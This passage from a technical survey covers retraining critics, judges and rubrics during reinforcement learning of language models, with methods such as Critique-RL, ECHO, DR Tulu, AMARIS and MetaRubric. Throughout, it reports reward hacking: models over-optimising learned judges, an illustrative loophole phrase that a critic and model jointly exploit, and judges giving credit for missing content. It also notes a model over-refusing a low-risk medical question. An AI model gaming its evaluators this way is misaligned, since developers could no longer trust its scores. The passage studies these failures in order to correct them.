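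If the critic's help stays too long, the model keeps improving with help but not without it. The training score doesn't reveal this problem, since it looks excellent until the help is removed. AutoScaffold reduces the risk by leaving at least half of the groups without the shared hints, which also gives the teacher measurements of success with and without help throughout the run.

When the critic comments only after the first answer, r1 already measures success without help. If r2 rises while r1 stays flat, the model is learning to use the critic but not to answer better without it. That may be what the developer wants if the model will always have a critic. If the model will work alone, the flat r1 is a reason to start training the first answer on the revisions, because just removing the comments would also remove the source of better answers.

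## Retraining the critic as the model improves

A model that will always have a critic needs comments that address the mistakes it makes now. Researchers call a critic stale when its comments address only the model's earlier mistakes. Retraining the critic fixes this, but it requires a way to reward comments, and there are no correct comments to grade them against.

### Rewarding verdicts and revisions

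A developer can reward the critic for correctly judging whether the first answer is right, or for writing comments that lead to a better revision. The judgment is easy to check against the known solution, but the critic can earn this reward by writing only "wrong", which gives the model little help. The score of the revised answer is closer to what the developer wants, but it also depends on how well the model uses the comment.

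Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, began by basing the critic's reward on revisions alone. They kept the answering model fixed and trained a 3-billion-parameter critic on school maths problems in three runs, each with a different reward. One used the revised answer's score (r2), and another used its gain over the first answer's score (r2 − r1). The third used a correction reward, which gave 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right answer, and 0 whenever the revised answer was wrong.

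None of these runs produced a good critic. With r2 or the gain, the critic became too cautious, so the model abandoned fewer right answers but corrected few additional wrong ones. With the correction reward, the critic encouraged changes too readily, and the model kept changing right answers to wrong ones. In every run, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other. It makes sense that r2 and the gain had similar effects, since, as in SCoRe, subtracting r1 doesn't change the average direction of the update.

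An invented example shows why these rewards distort the critic's verdicts. Suppose the model keeps any answer the critic calls right. When the critic calls an answer wrong, the model corrects 30% of wrong answers but keeps only 50% of right ones. If the first answer is right with probability p, an accurate critic would call it right when p is above 0.5. Calling it wrong gains 0.3(1 − p) in expected r2 and loses 0.5p, so the critic gets more reward for approving any answer with p above 0.375, including many that are probably wrong. The correction reward subtracts only 0.2 for spoiling a right answer, so the expected loss is 0.1p, and the critic gets more reward for calling an answer wrong whenever p is below 0.75.

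Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages of 500 steps. In the first, the critic receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the checking program's and 0 otherwise. In the second, it receives r2 plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, and a KL penalty keeps it close to the critic from the first stage. They also removed parts of the scheme to see what each contributed. The figures are percentages for the 3-billion-parameter critic on MATH and on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions.

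| Training of the critic | MATH: revised answers right | MATH: verdicts right | AQuA: revised answers right | AQuA: verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| First stage only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Second stage only | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Both, but no verdict reward or KL penalty in the second | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |
| Both, with the gain instead of r2 | 48.2 | 82.6 | 53.9 | 68.4 |
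| Both, with the correction reward instead of r2 | 47.7 | 82.0 | 54.7 | 68.4 |

Without a critic, the model solved 36.9% of the MATH problems. A critic trained only to imitate example comments raised this to 44.2%, and reinforcement learning added another 4.4 points, for a total improvement of 11.7. Starting with verdicts added 1 point on MATH, and keeping the verdict reward and its KL penalty in the second stage added 1.3. The AQuA results are harder to interpret. Replacing r2 with the gain should make no difference on average, so the 2.8-point drop in accuracy that followed is probably chance variation between runs. Most of the other differences on AQuA are no larger.

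Repeating both stages raised accuracy on MATH from 48.6% to 51.0% and verdict accuracy from 82.8% to 86.5%. The answering model did not change, so the gains came from training the critic further, not from adapting it to new mistakes.

### Updating the model and the critic together

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, introduced ECHO, which updates both the model and the critic at every training step. The model attempts a task once and receives a score, r1. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight separate comments. The model then tries the task eight more times, each time with a different comment in its prompt, and each new attempt receives a score, r2. GRPO compares the eight new attempts to update the model and the eight comments to update the critic. As with Tang and colleagues' chart model, the new attempts all share one first attempt, so the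 model gains nothing by making that first attempt worse.

The critic's reward is a weighted gain. Li and colleagues argue that an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 is harder to achieve than one from 0.10 to 0.15 and should earn more. They give a small gain at score s the weight 1/(1 − s + η), where η is a small constant that keeps the weight finite at a perfect score. The reward adds up these weighted gains between the two scores, which means taking the integral of the weight:

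∫ ds / (1 − s + η) from r1 to r2 = ln[(1 − r1 + η) / (1 − r2 + η)]

With η = 0.05, a rise in the score from 0.90 to 0.95 gives a reward of ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.405, which is 7.5 times the reward for a rise from 0.10 to 0.15, ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.054. The experiments used η = 0.1, for which the rewards are 0.288 and 0.051. A fall between the same two scores gives the same reward with a minus sign.

However, GRPO removes much of this difference, because the comments in a group share the same r1 and GRPO ignores any overall shift or scaling of the scores. The two formulas still space the scores within a group differently. Suppose three comments lead to scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. The plain gain gives them advantages of −1.39, +0.46 and +0.93, while ECHO's formula gives −1.31, +0.18 and +1.12. ECHO's formula therefore pushes the critic more strongly towards the comment that led to a perfect score and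 less strongly towards the one that led to 0.9.

The formula can also encourage risky advice. A comment that always leads to a score of 0.8 has a higher average score than one that leads to 1.0 half the time and 0.55 otherwise, but with η = 0.1 the formula gives the second comment 0.25 more reward on average. This changes the critic's goal, which may be acceptable if only perfect results matter. When every score is either 0 or 1, the formula produces the same advantages as the plain gain.

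Li and colleagues compared the two rewards on tasks with partial credit. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, ECHO's formula raised the score from 86.69 to 90.03 on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 78.55 to 82.88 on SciWorld, which simulates science experiments. They say the benefit was larger on WebShop because the model was closer to a perfect score there. But in their results, only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gained more on WebShop than on SciWorld, so the formula may help for some other reason.

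### ECHO against a frozen critic

Li and colleagues tested whether the critic needs to keep learning by freezing it and leaving the rest of ECHO unchanged. DeepSearch, in the last column, is a question-answering task that requires several searches.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO without a critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
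| Qwen3-4B, ECHO | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO without a critic | 83.55 | 89.50 | 81.24 | 42.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, frozen critic | 84.99 | 92.50 | 72.19 | 42.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ECHO | 89.97 | 93.75 | 85.63 | 46.75 |

Freezing the critic lowered the smaller model's score by 8.3 points on average (the paper gives 9.25, which doesn't match its own results) and the larger model's by 6.0. On SciWorld, training with a frozen critic was much worse than training without a critic. Li and colleagues suggest that the model followed redundant or misdirected comments, whose effects accumulated over a long task. ECHO took 11% to 25% more training time than GRPO, depending on the task.

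This comparison may exaggerate the harm from staleness. The frozen critic appears to be the starting model, which had received no training as a critic for these tasks, so its comments could have been poor from the first step. A cleaner test would train a critic on the model's early mistakes, freeze it, and then continue training the model. The training curves give better evidence of harm from staleness, at least for WebShop, where the run with the frozen critic did well early but then slowed, and ECHO overtook it.

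The model's mistakes changed during training. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose failed attempts from early, middle and late checkpoints, and the most common diagnoses shifted on all four tasks. The trained critic's comments changed too. On WebShop, the share that gave only general guidance fell from 62% to 9%, and the share that identified a precise error or decision rose from 13% to 42%.

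These later comments were also useful. In a separate test, Li and colleagues compared retries made with and without the critic's comments. Late in training on WebShop, retries with comments improved on the first attempt by an average of 7.54 points, compared with 0.23 for retries without them. Early in training, the gains were 6.54 and 0.81 points.

### Taking turns

ECHO's tasks have scoring rules, but for an essay or a research report, a judge model has to decide whether a revision is better. The model might ignore the critic's comment and improve the text anyway. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* therefore gives the judge the instruction, the first answer, the comment and the revised answer. The judge assesses whether the comment identifies a real weakness, whether the model followed it, whether the targeted aspect improved, and whether everything still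 fits the instruction. It then gives a single score from 1 to 10, called TAISCORE, which is the critic's reward.

Training has three rounds, each with two steps. First, GRPO trains the critic by comparing four comments on each first answer, while the model stays fixed. Then the critic stays fixed while DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model on pairs of answers. Each pair contains a first answer and a revision that a judge preferred without seeing the comment. DPO makes the revision more likely relative to the first answer, without calculating a reward. The model learns to produce the revised answer from the prompt alone, as in self-distillation.

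With alternating updates, only the critic or the model trains at any one time. The model stays fixed while the critic trains, so a comment that worked at the start of the critic's step still works at the end. But the critic can become outdated while the model trains.

The researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on WritingBench and on DeepResearch-Gym, which evaluates research reports. The last column gives the share of a reference's key points that the report covers, according to a judge.

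| Source of the revisions used in training | WritingBench score | Key points covered |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 72.33 | 71.93% |
| Untrained critic with about 120 billion parameters | 75.41 | 73.46% |
| 8B critic rewarded for better revisions | 75.63 | 74.37% |
| 8B critic rewarded for the quality of its comments alone | 75.18 | 74.19% |
| 8B critic rewarded by TAISCORE, trained once | 75.96 | 75.21% |
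| The same reward, with three alternating rounds | 76.72 | 76.14% |

Alternating the updates raised the WritingBench score by 0.76 points and the share of key points covered by 0.93 percentage points. The gains are small, but the standard deviations over three sets of outputs were only about 0.1. All three sets came from the same trained model, so the deviations don't measure how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training. In a blind comparison on 50 writing prompts, a majority of the three annotators preferred the alternating method's answers on 36 prompts and the answers from the model trained with a critic that was trained only once on 5.

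Both methods used the same total number of training prompts and answer pairs. But the alternating method also collected new first answers and revisions from the improved model in each round, while the other method collected all of them from the starting model. These newer examples might have helped even if the critic had stayed the same after the first round. Separating their effect from that of retraining the critic would require a run that updates the model three times with the first round's critic.

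Another experiment supports the idea that criticism should fit the model that receives it. The researchers trained three critics in the same way, each with a different answering model, and then used each critic to help the 8-billion-parameter model. The critic trained with that model raised its WritingBench score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the one trained with a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family and 2.29 for the one trained with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A weaker model is only a rough stand-in for an earlier version of the same model, but the result suggests that an outdated critic would be less useful while still providing much of the benefit.

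### When a fixed evaluator becomes misleading

An evaluator that only gives scores can also become outdated, as happened in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. The researchers trained a model to propose changes to the way other language models learn. Testing each proposal required a full training run, so a second language model with fixed parameters, GPT-6-sol, predicted the results from a list of past experiments in its prompt. To recalibrate GPT-6-sol, the researchers carried out some of the current model's most highly rated proposals and added the results to the list.

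Two measurements compare the fixed predictor with the recalibrated one. Sign agreement is the share of proposals that the predictor places on the correct side of their group's average. The wrong-reinforcement rate is the share of proposals with a positive predicted advantage that actually performed below average. Training wrongly makes these proposals more likely.

| Training step | Sign agreement, fixed | Sign agreement, recalibrated | Wrong reinforcement, fixed |
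|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 18% |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 46% |
| 128 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 55% |

The recalibrated predictor's wrong-reinforcement rate stayed between 30% and 36% at these steps, and its rewards remained useful. By the end, the fixed predictor was pushing the model in the wrong direction more than half the time.

At step 16, the researchers had not yet recalibrated anything and both runs used the same list of experiments, so the difference between 0.78 and 0.68 gives an idea of how much two runs can differ by chance. Scoring the same proposals with the old and new lists provides more convincing evidence. At step 128, the predictor ranked pairs of proposals correctly 61% of the time with the updated list and 44% with the original.

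For example, the original list had no record of one change to the number of tokens per update in NanoChat, a small language model. The predictor gave this change a reward of about +1, but its real value was −1.46. With the fixed predictor, the share of NanoChat proposals that included the change rose from about 30% to 79% by step 64. In the run that updated the predictor, the researchers tested seven proposals with the change, and five made NanoChat worse. The predicted reward then fell to −1.66, and the share of proposals with the change fell to 8%.

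The choice of proposals to test mattered too. With 200 real experiments in total, testing the most highly rated proposals led to an average improvement of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Testing randomly chosen proposals from the current model led to an improvement of 10.8, less than the 14.8 from adding 100 random experiments to the list before training. Training is about to reinforce the highest-rated proposals, so errors in their scores do the most harm. A developer with a limited budget for human or expert checks could likewise choose the highest-rated answers for review.

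### Retraining a reward model on new preferences

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a judge on people's choices between pairs of answers and then train the model to raise the judge's score. In iterated RLHF, they collect new choices on the latest model's answers, retrain the judge, and train the model again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested when this reduces over-optimisation, which is the gaming of a learned judge.

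A judge with 7 billion parameters simulated the human choices and measured real quality. The judges used in training had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the answering model had 410 million. After one round, real quality collapsed once the model had moved far from its starting point, at a KL divergence of about 200. After four rounds, every tested way of combining old and new choices prevented this collapse, as long as the model restarted from its original version in each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

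Retraining the critic on all the choices collected so far worked best. Using only the newest choices, or a mixed sample of constant size, gave smaller improvements. Part of the advantage probably comes from having more data, since the pooled set grows with every round. Averaging the scores or parameters of successive critics did no better than using the latest critic alone when the critics were small. With larger critics, averaging the scores worked almost as well as pooling the data.

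Restarting from the original model in each new round was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest model, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, even though the judge kept receiving new data. Starting from a blend of old and new parameters improved the model steadily on average, but did not fix the worst runs.

These results suggest keeping old examples when retraining the critic and being ready to return to an earlier copy of the model. Correcting the critic may not fix a model that has already learned bad habits, especially if the model's answers have become too similar for training to find alternatives. However, the experiments used models that are tiny by current standards and a simulated labeller, which is more consistent than real people.

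### Updating a judge without new labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the original human choices instead of collecting new ones. When they retrain the judge, they give each old pair of answers the weight

w = [π_now(a) × π_now(b)] / [π_old(a) × π_old(b)]

Here a and b are the two answers, and π_now and π_old are the probabilities that the current and original models assign to them. If the current model is twice as likely as the original to write one answer and three times as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times as much. The judge's training therefore gives more weight to answers like those the model writes now.

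Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with enough data and weights below a fixed limit, the retrained judge approaches the best judge of its kind for the current model's answers. An ordinary judge may not, even with unlimited data, because it learns to be accurate on the original model's answers. Recalculating the weights after every update would take too much computation, so they retrain the judge at intervals. They report better results than standard RLHF on a summarisation task and a chatbot task.

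The weights can become extreme for long answers, as can the ratio that Song and colleagues left out of self-distillation. If both answers in a pair have become 145 times as likely, the pair gets a weight of about 21,000. One remedy is to raise the weights to a power below 1. A power of 0.1 would reduce 21,000 to about 2.7, but the correction would be only partial.

Reweighting also can't provide information that the old data lacks. If the model has discovered a loophole that appears in none of the old answers, the judge can't learn from them that the loophole is bad. For example, the harmful NanoChat change was missing from the original records, and only new experiments revealed its effect. Reweighting is therefore best for keeping a judge accurate between rounds of new labels.

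### Shared blind spots

ECHO trains the model and the critic with scores from the same source. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if those scores are biased, the critic may learn to exploit the evaluator and pass the same fault on to the model.

Suppose a judge gives a point to any answer containing the sentence "I have checked this result". Without a critic, the model has to write the sentence by chance, but a critic can recommend it in a comment. The revision scores higher, so the critic learns to repeat the advice and the model learns to follow it. Both training scores rise, and the critic appears to be improving because its comments lead to larger gains in score.

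ECHO's prompt could make such a loophole easier to find. It gives the critic the official scoring criteria and tells it to treat the score as correct. This is reasonable when a program checks whether the model bought the right product, but risky when the score comes from a fallible judge. Retraining the critic doesn't close the loophole, because the critic is already doing what it is rewarded for. The developer has to correct the judge or rewrite its criteria.

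TAISCORE offers some protection, because the judge must decide that the comment addresses a real weakness. But the same judge rates the revision, so if it is wrong about what makes writing good, both ratings would be affected. To check for errors specific to that judge, the researchers rescored 800 sets of answers and comments with Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company. The two judges chose the same best comment for 89.5% of prompts and agreed on 77.9% of pairs without ties. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on the quirks of one judge, though two language models with the same instructions can share a bias that people don't have. The human comparison is small, but it is better evidence against a shared bias.

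### Comments that give away the answer

*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* warns that a critic rewarded for r2 can also succeed by solving the problem for the model. In the price problem, the comment "The final price is 4% lower" earns the full reward if the model copies it. A reward for correct verdicts doesn't discourage this, because a critic that knows the solution can also tell whether the first answer is right.

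How much harm this does depends on the purpose of the run. If the model is being trained to write the revised answer without the comment, it can still learn from a stronger critic's solution. If the model will keep its critic after training, copying the solution adds nothing to what the critic could do alone, and the model won't have learned to use an explanation when the critic doesn't know the answer.

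ECHO's prompt limits the critic to one or two brief, high-level suggestions and forbids references to specific parts of the model's attempt. These limits make it harder for the critic to give the model a full solution, but the reward doesn't enforce them. The rise in comments about precise errors may mean that training made the critic follow these instructions less closely. Those comments probably helped the model, so the reward would favour them.

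A developer could withhold the reward from any comment that contains the final answer, such as "4% lower", which a program can easily search for. But the critic could still write "multiply 0.8 by 1.2 and compare the result with 1", which leaves the model almost nothing to work out. To find these cases, the developer can ask the critic to solve the same problems by itself. If the model's revised answers are right on nearly the same problems as the critic's, and repeat the critic's mistakes on the others, the critic is probably supplying solutions.

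## Rewriting the scoring criteria during training

Retraining the critic doesn't close loopholes in the rubric, so the developer has to rewrite the criteria. Even a rubric without loopholes can stop helping the model learn once every answer meets its criteria.

### How a criterion drops out of the score

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, calculate an answer's score as a weighted average:

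score = Σ wₖJₖ / (sum of the positive weights)

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k and Jₖ is the judge's mark for it, which is 0, 0.5 or 1. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, so they lower the score of any answer that has the fault.

Suppose the question is why leaves turn yellow in autumn, and the model writes four answers. The criteria, weights and marks are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
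|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that chlorophyll breaks down | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Says that the yellow pigments were already there | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cites a source | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| GRPO advantage | | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

The chlorophyll criterion adds 3/6 = 0.5 to every score, and GRPO removes that 0.5 when it subtracts the group average. Without the criterion, the scores would be 1.00, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and the advantages would be the same. Half of the rubric's weight therefore has no effect on this update. In versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, such as Critique-GRPO, the criterion halves every advantage, because its weight still counts in the score's denominator.

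A criterion that no answer meets drops out in the same way. But a criterion that every answer meets still guards against losing the skill, because an answer that stopped mentioning chlorophyll would score 0.5 lower. Similarly, Shao and colleagues switched off a separate reward for citations after 650 training steps because it had levelled off and was slowing training, but citation quality later fell. They switched the reward back on at step 3,350.

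### Writing criteria from the current answers

DR Tulu is a model with 8 billion parameters that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long answer with citations. Before training, Shao and colleagues run a search for most of the training questions and have a language model write initial criteria from the results. These criteria stay in force for the whole run. Each training step then adds and removes others:

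1. The model writes eight answers to a question, running its own searches for each.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the eight answers, their search results and the existing criteria, and writes up to five new criteria. Positive ones describe strengths or useful facts that the rubric overlooks. Negative ones describe faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate.
3. GPT-4.1-mini marks all eight answers on the initial and added criteria, and GRPO updates the model.
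4. The program deletes any added criterion on which all eight answers got the same mark. Of the rest, it keeps the five with the widest spread of marks.

The criteria can contain facts that most of the answers lack, because GPT-4.1 receives the results of all eight sets of searches. They are also more specific than criteria written without a search. Shao and colleagues found that 52% of the added criteria and 56% of the initial ones stated what an answer should say, compared with 22% of those a language model wrote without searching. An answer can satisfy a vague criterion such as "discusses benchmarks" with a passing mention.

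Choosing criteria by their spread can favor minor criteria over important ones. A pass-or-fail criterion that half the answers meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that detects a dangerous error in one answer in eight has a standard deviation of 0.33. The program would keep the first even if it concerned a minor point of style. GPT-4.1's instructions call for criteria that separate good answers from bad ones, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

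In a small trial, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey paper about a method of combining search with language models. The only initial criterion was that the answer should mention the first paper on the method. Some answers unexpectedly contained Python code, which this criterion did not penalize. When the criteria could change during training, they came to include a penalty for irrelevant code, and such answers became less common. The fixed rubric was deliberately minimal, but few developers would think to include a criterion against Python code in a survey paper.

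### Evolving criteria against fixed ones

Shao and colleagues also compared three kinds of fixed rubric, training for 500 steps with each. The average covers SQAv2, which tests answers to questions about scientific literature, as well as HealthBench and two other research benchmarks.

| Criteria | SQAv2 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 73.4 | 54.7 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 80.6 | 54.8 |
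| Written for each question from memory | 83.2 | 55.6 |
| Written for each question after a search | 82.8 | 56.7 |

Searching first gave the best average, but almost all of the improvement over the starting model came from SQAv2. On the other three benchmarks, the scores changed by +0.4, −1.7 and −0.1 points.

In a longer comparison, removing the evolving criteria and keeping only the initial search-based ones lowered the average over three benchmarks by up to 2 points. The gap widened during training, as expected if the initial criteria gradually stop distinguishing between answers. But the full 4,000-step run raised the four-benchmark average from 53.9 to 65.6, so the evolving criteria probably account for only a small part of the gain.

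Training did not require a strong judge. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 59.6 with the GPT models and 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, DR Tulu's starting model, wrote and applied the criteria. Shao and colleagues also report that the runs with the highest training scores did not always do best on the benchmarks. They suspect this is partly because the model learned to exploit the training judge's preferences, which new criteria can't prevent if the same judge applies them.

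### Keeping a memory of past revisions

DR Tulu bases its new criteria on the eight answers at hand, so nothing prevents GPT-4.1 from repeating a revision that caused trouble 100 steps earlier. To address this, *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores a record of past evaluations and consults it before each revision.

At every step, a language model diagnoses each answer, looking for signs of gaming, flaws in the criteria and skills to teach next. A second model combines the diagnoses into a summary. It then retrieves the summaries of the previous four steps, runs about ten searches of the whole memory for similar problems, and chooses one of three kinds of update:

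- If the model seems to be gaming the rubric, a defensive update changes the criteria or weights that reward the behaviour.
- If the criteria are saturated and the memory confirms that the model has mastered them, a curriculum update raises the standard.
- If the model is learning normally, a maintenance update leaves the rubric stable, apart from tidying it.

In an update, AMARIS can create, reword, delete, reweight, merge or split criteria. In one medical example, a user had missed a dose of amoxicillin and asked whether to double the next one. The model refused to advise but still earned points for caution and for recommending a pharmacist. AMARIS had a record in memory that an earlier broad penalty for refusals had led to overly direct answers about dangerous doses, so it made narrower changes. It cut the weights for cautious language and for recommending a professional by about half,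 and added 0.90 for giving standard guidance with warning signs. It also added a penalty of 0.75 for refusing a low-risk question without offering a next step or a reason.

Defensive updates made up 53% of all updates in the first 80 steps, and maintenance updates made up 75% in the last 80. The memory also made the revisions steadier. Across three runs, AMARIS reversed 75 edits within eight steps of making them when it had the memory, compared with 118 without it.

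The most useful experiment for a developer separates the benefit of better criteria from the benefit of changing them during training. Wu and colleagues took the final rubric from a full AMARIS run and used it unchanged to train a new copy of the model from the start.

| Criteria | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | WritingBench | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric, frozen | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 | 53.1 |
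| Revised without memory | 39.1 | 33.9 | 57.4 | 53.2 |
| Final rubric, frozen from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 | 54.5 |
| Revised with memory | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 | 54.8 |

Training with the final rubric frozen gave about 86% of the improvement over training with the initial rubric frozen. Wu and colleagues argue that the rest comes from matching the criteria to the stage of training. That is plausible, but the remaining difference averages only 0.24 points, and repeated tests of a single trained model varied by 0.3 to 1.2 points depending on the benchmark. Most of the improvement seems to come from having good criteria, although finding them here took a full training run.

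By default, AMARIS uses the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, both to score answers and to diagnose gaming. If the model doesn't detect a trick when scoring, it may not detect it in the diagnosis either.

### When the judge credits missing content

Rewriting a criterion helps only if the judge applies it properly. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) describe a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still awards the point, which Fan and Yoon call vacuous credit.

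One experiment tested whether judges would still award a point after the text that earned it was removed. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had each earned a point for some criterion, deleting everything that satisfied that criterion but leaving general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still awarded 82.0% of the points it had given to the intact answers, and GPT-5.4-mini still awarded 69.8%. When a model was trained with these judges, its training score rose while its score from a panel of three stronger judges fell.

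MetaRubric therefore has the judge give three marks for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest mark becomes the score for that criterion. In the stent example, the judge might wrongly give 1 for satisfaction, but the score would still be 0 if the judge gave 0 for required content because the question was missing. The judge can still make the same mistake on all three marks, so Fan and Yoon add a reward from a small reader model, which has to answer factual questions using only the answer being judged.

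Training proceeds in stages, with the criteria and weights fixed within each stage. At the end of a stage, a separate grading of recent answers measures how often the model fails each group of criteria. MetaRubric then updates the group's weight:

new weight = old weight × exp(η × (group's failure rate − average failure rate))

If two groups have failure rates of 60% and 20% and η = 1, the first group's weight rises by 22% and the second's falls by 18%. MetaRubric also limits each change and never lets an optional criterion outweigh a corresponding essential one. SPARD instead gives more weight to criteria on which the model is improving, so it would lower the weight of a skill on which the model was stuck.

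The model's recent answers can also show that a criterion needs rewording. For example, "Considers the patient's location" might become "Asks for the patient's location" because a judge could easily misread the original. But adjusting criteria to the model's answers could turn the rubric into a description of what the model already does. To guard against this, Fan and Yoon compare every revision with the meaning of the initial rubric and accept it only if it also improves the judge's agreement with reference judgments on held-out cases.

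MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6.00 to 20.40 points over GRPO with a fixed judge, depending on the model. On the harder part of HealthBench, the gains were about 2.5 to 3.2 points. These results are for the whole method, including the stricter marking and the reader model, so they don't measure the effect of the rewritten criteria alone.

### Letting a critic choose what to check

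Some tasks have too many criteria to list. A program has to work on every possible input, and a biography can contain dozens of claims. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from AMARIS) trains a critic to name the criterion that an answer is most likely to fail. An external validator then checks whether the answer meets it. For a program, the critic proposes a test and the validator runs it. For a biography, the critic picks a claim and the validator compares it with Wikipedia.

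If the validator confirms the fault, the critic earns 1 and the model earns 0. If it doesn't, the model earns 1 and the critic 0. The objective is

max over the model, min over the critic, of the average of R(answer, criterion)

where R is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it fails. An answer meets every criterion exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so a perfect critic would make one check as informative as checking everything. In a biography with 25 claims, one of them false, a random check finds the error 4% of the time. A good critic finds it far more often, and because it trains alongside the model, it can follow the model's errors as they change.

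This critic's comment is used only to decide the score. The model never reads it, whereas the critics in earlier sections gave the model advice. DPO then trains the model to prefer passing answers to failing ones, and trains the critic to prefer faults that the validator confirmed.

After RLAC training, 88.9% of the claims in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies were correct, compared with 65.3% before it and 86.7% for a method that checks every claim. RLAC used 76,800 checks, while the exhaustive method used 438,949. Part of RLAC's advantage over exhaustive checking came from making fewer claims, since its biographies contained fewer false claims but also slightly fewer correct ones (24.3 against 25.1). In programming, RLAC scored higher on average than two earlier methods while using 9% of their training data.

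The method depends on a reliable validator, which rarely exists for essays or advice. It also treats all faults alike, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as an invented criminal conviction. If the critic never missed an error, a biography with one false claim would score the same as one with ten. An imperfect critic helps here because it is more likely to catch an error in the biography with ten.

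### Updating the judge from an expert's comments

A human expert could correct the judge, but can read only a small fraction of the answers in a training run. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) test whether a few detailed comments are enough to correct the judge. In their experiments, a stronger language model takes the place of the human expert, and the judge starts as a copy of the model being trained.

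In one setting, Qwen3-8B writes short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 is the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 plans a first experiment for research proposals on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), and Claude Opus 4.5 is the expert.

In the main version of the method, a strong model reads the expert's comments on ten answers and writes a rubric for the judge's prompt. It does this 20 times for the stories and 10 times for the plans. Ye and Benton keep the three rubrics whose scores agree best with the expert's on held-out answers and average their scores during training. Every 50 training steps, the expert scores 100 new answers. If the expert's score has dropped by at least one standard deviation, the model being trained is over-optimising against the judge, so they stop training, collect new comments and rewrite the rubric.

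They measure success by the performance gap recovered:

(expert's score after training − score at the start) / (score after training directly on the expert's scores − score at the start)

Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 expert samples and raised the score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans.

| Judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, never updated | 8% | 39% |
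| Prompt updated with rubrics | up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Parameters fine-tuned on the expert's comments and scores | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

For stories, the rewritten prompt clearly improved results, by roughly 14 points on the expert's scale, using about 3,000 expert samples. For research plans, it did no better than leaving the prompt unchanged. In both settings, nearly all the gain came from the first rubric. Ye and Benton think a judge becomes harder to correct through its prompt once the model has trained against that judge. They also found over-optimisation difficult to reverse, as Wolf and colleagues did when they kept training the same model through successive rounds.

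Writing a rubric took only ten of the expert's comments. Most of the expert's work went into choosing between rubrics and checking for over-optimisation, so a developer will need more of the expert's time than the comments alone take. Real experts may also be less consistent than Claude. And because the expert both corrects the judge and measures the result, these experiments can't detect a fault in the expert's taste.

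### Repairing the criteria before training

If a good frozen rubric can provide most of the benefit, it makes sense to look for loopholes in it before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by having language models alternately attack and repair the rubric.

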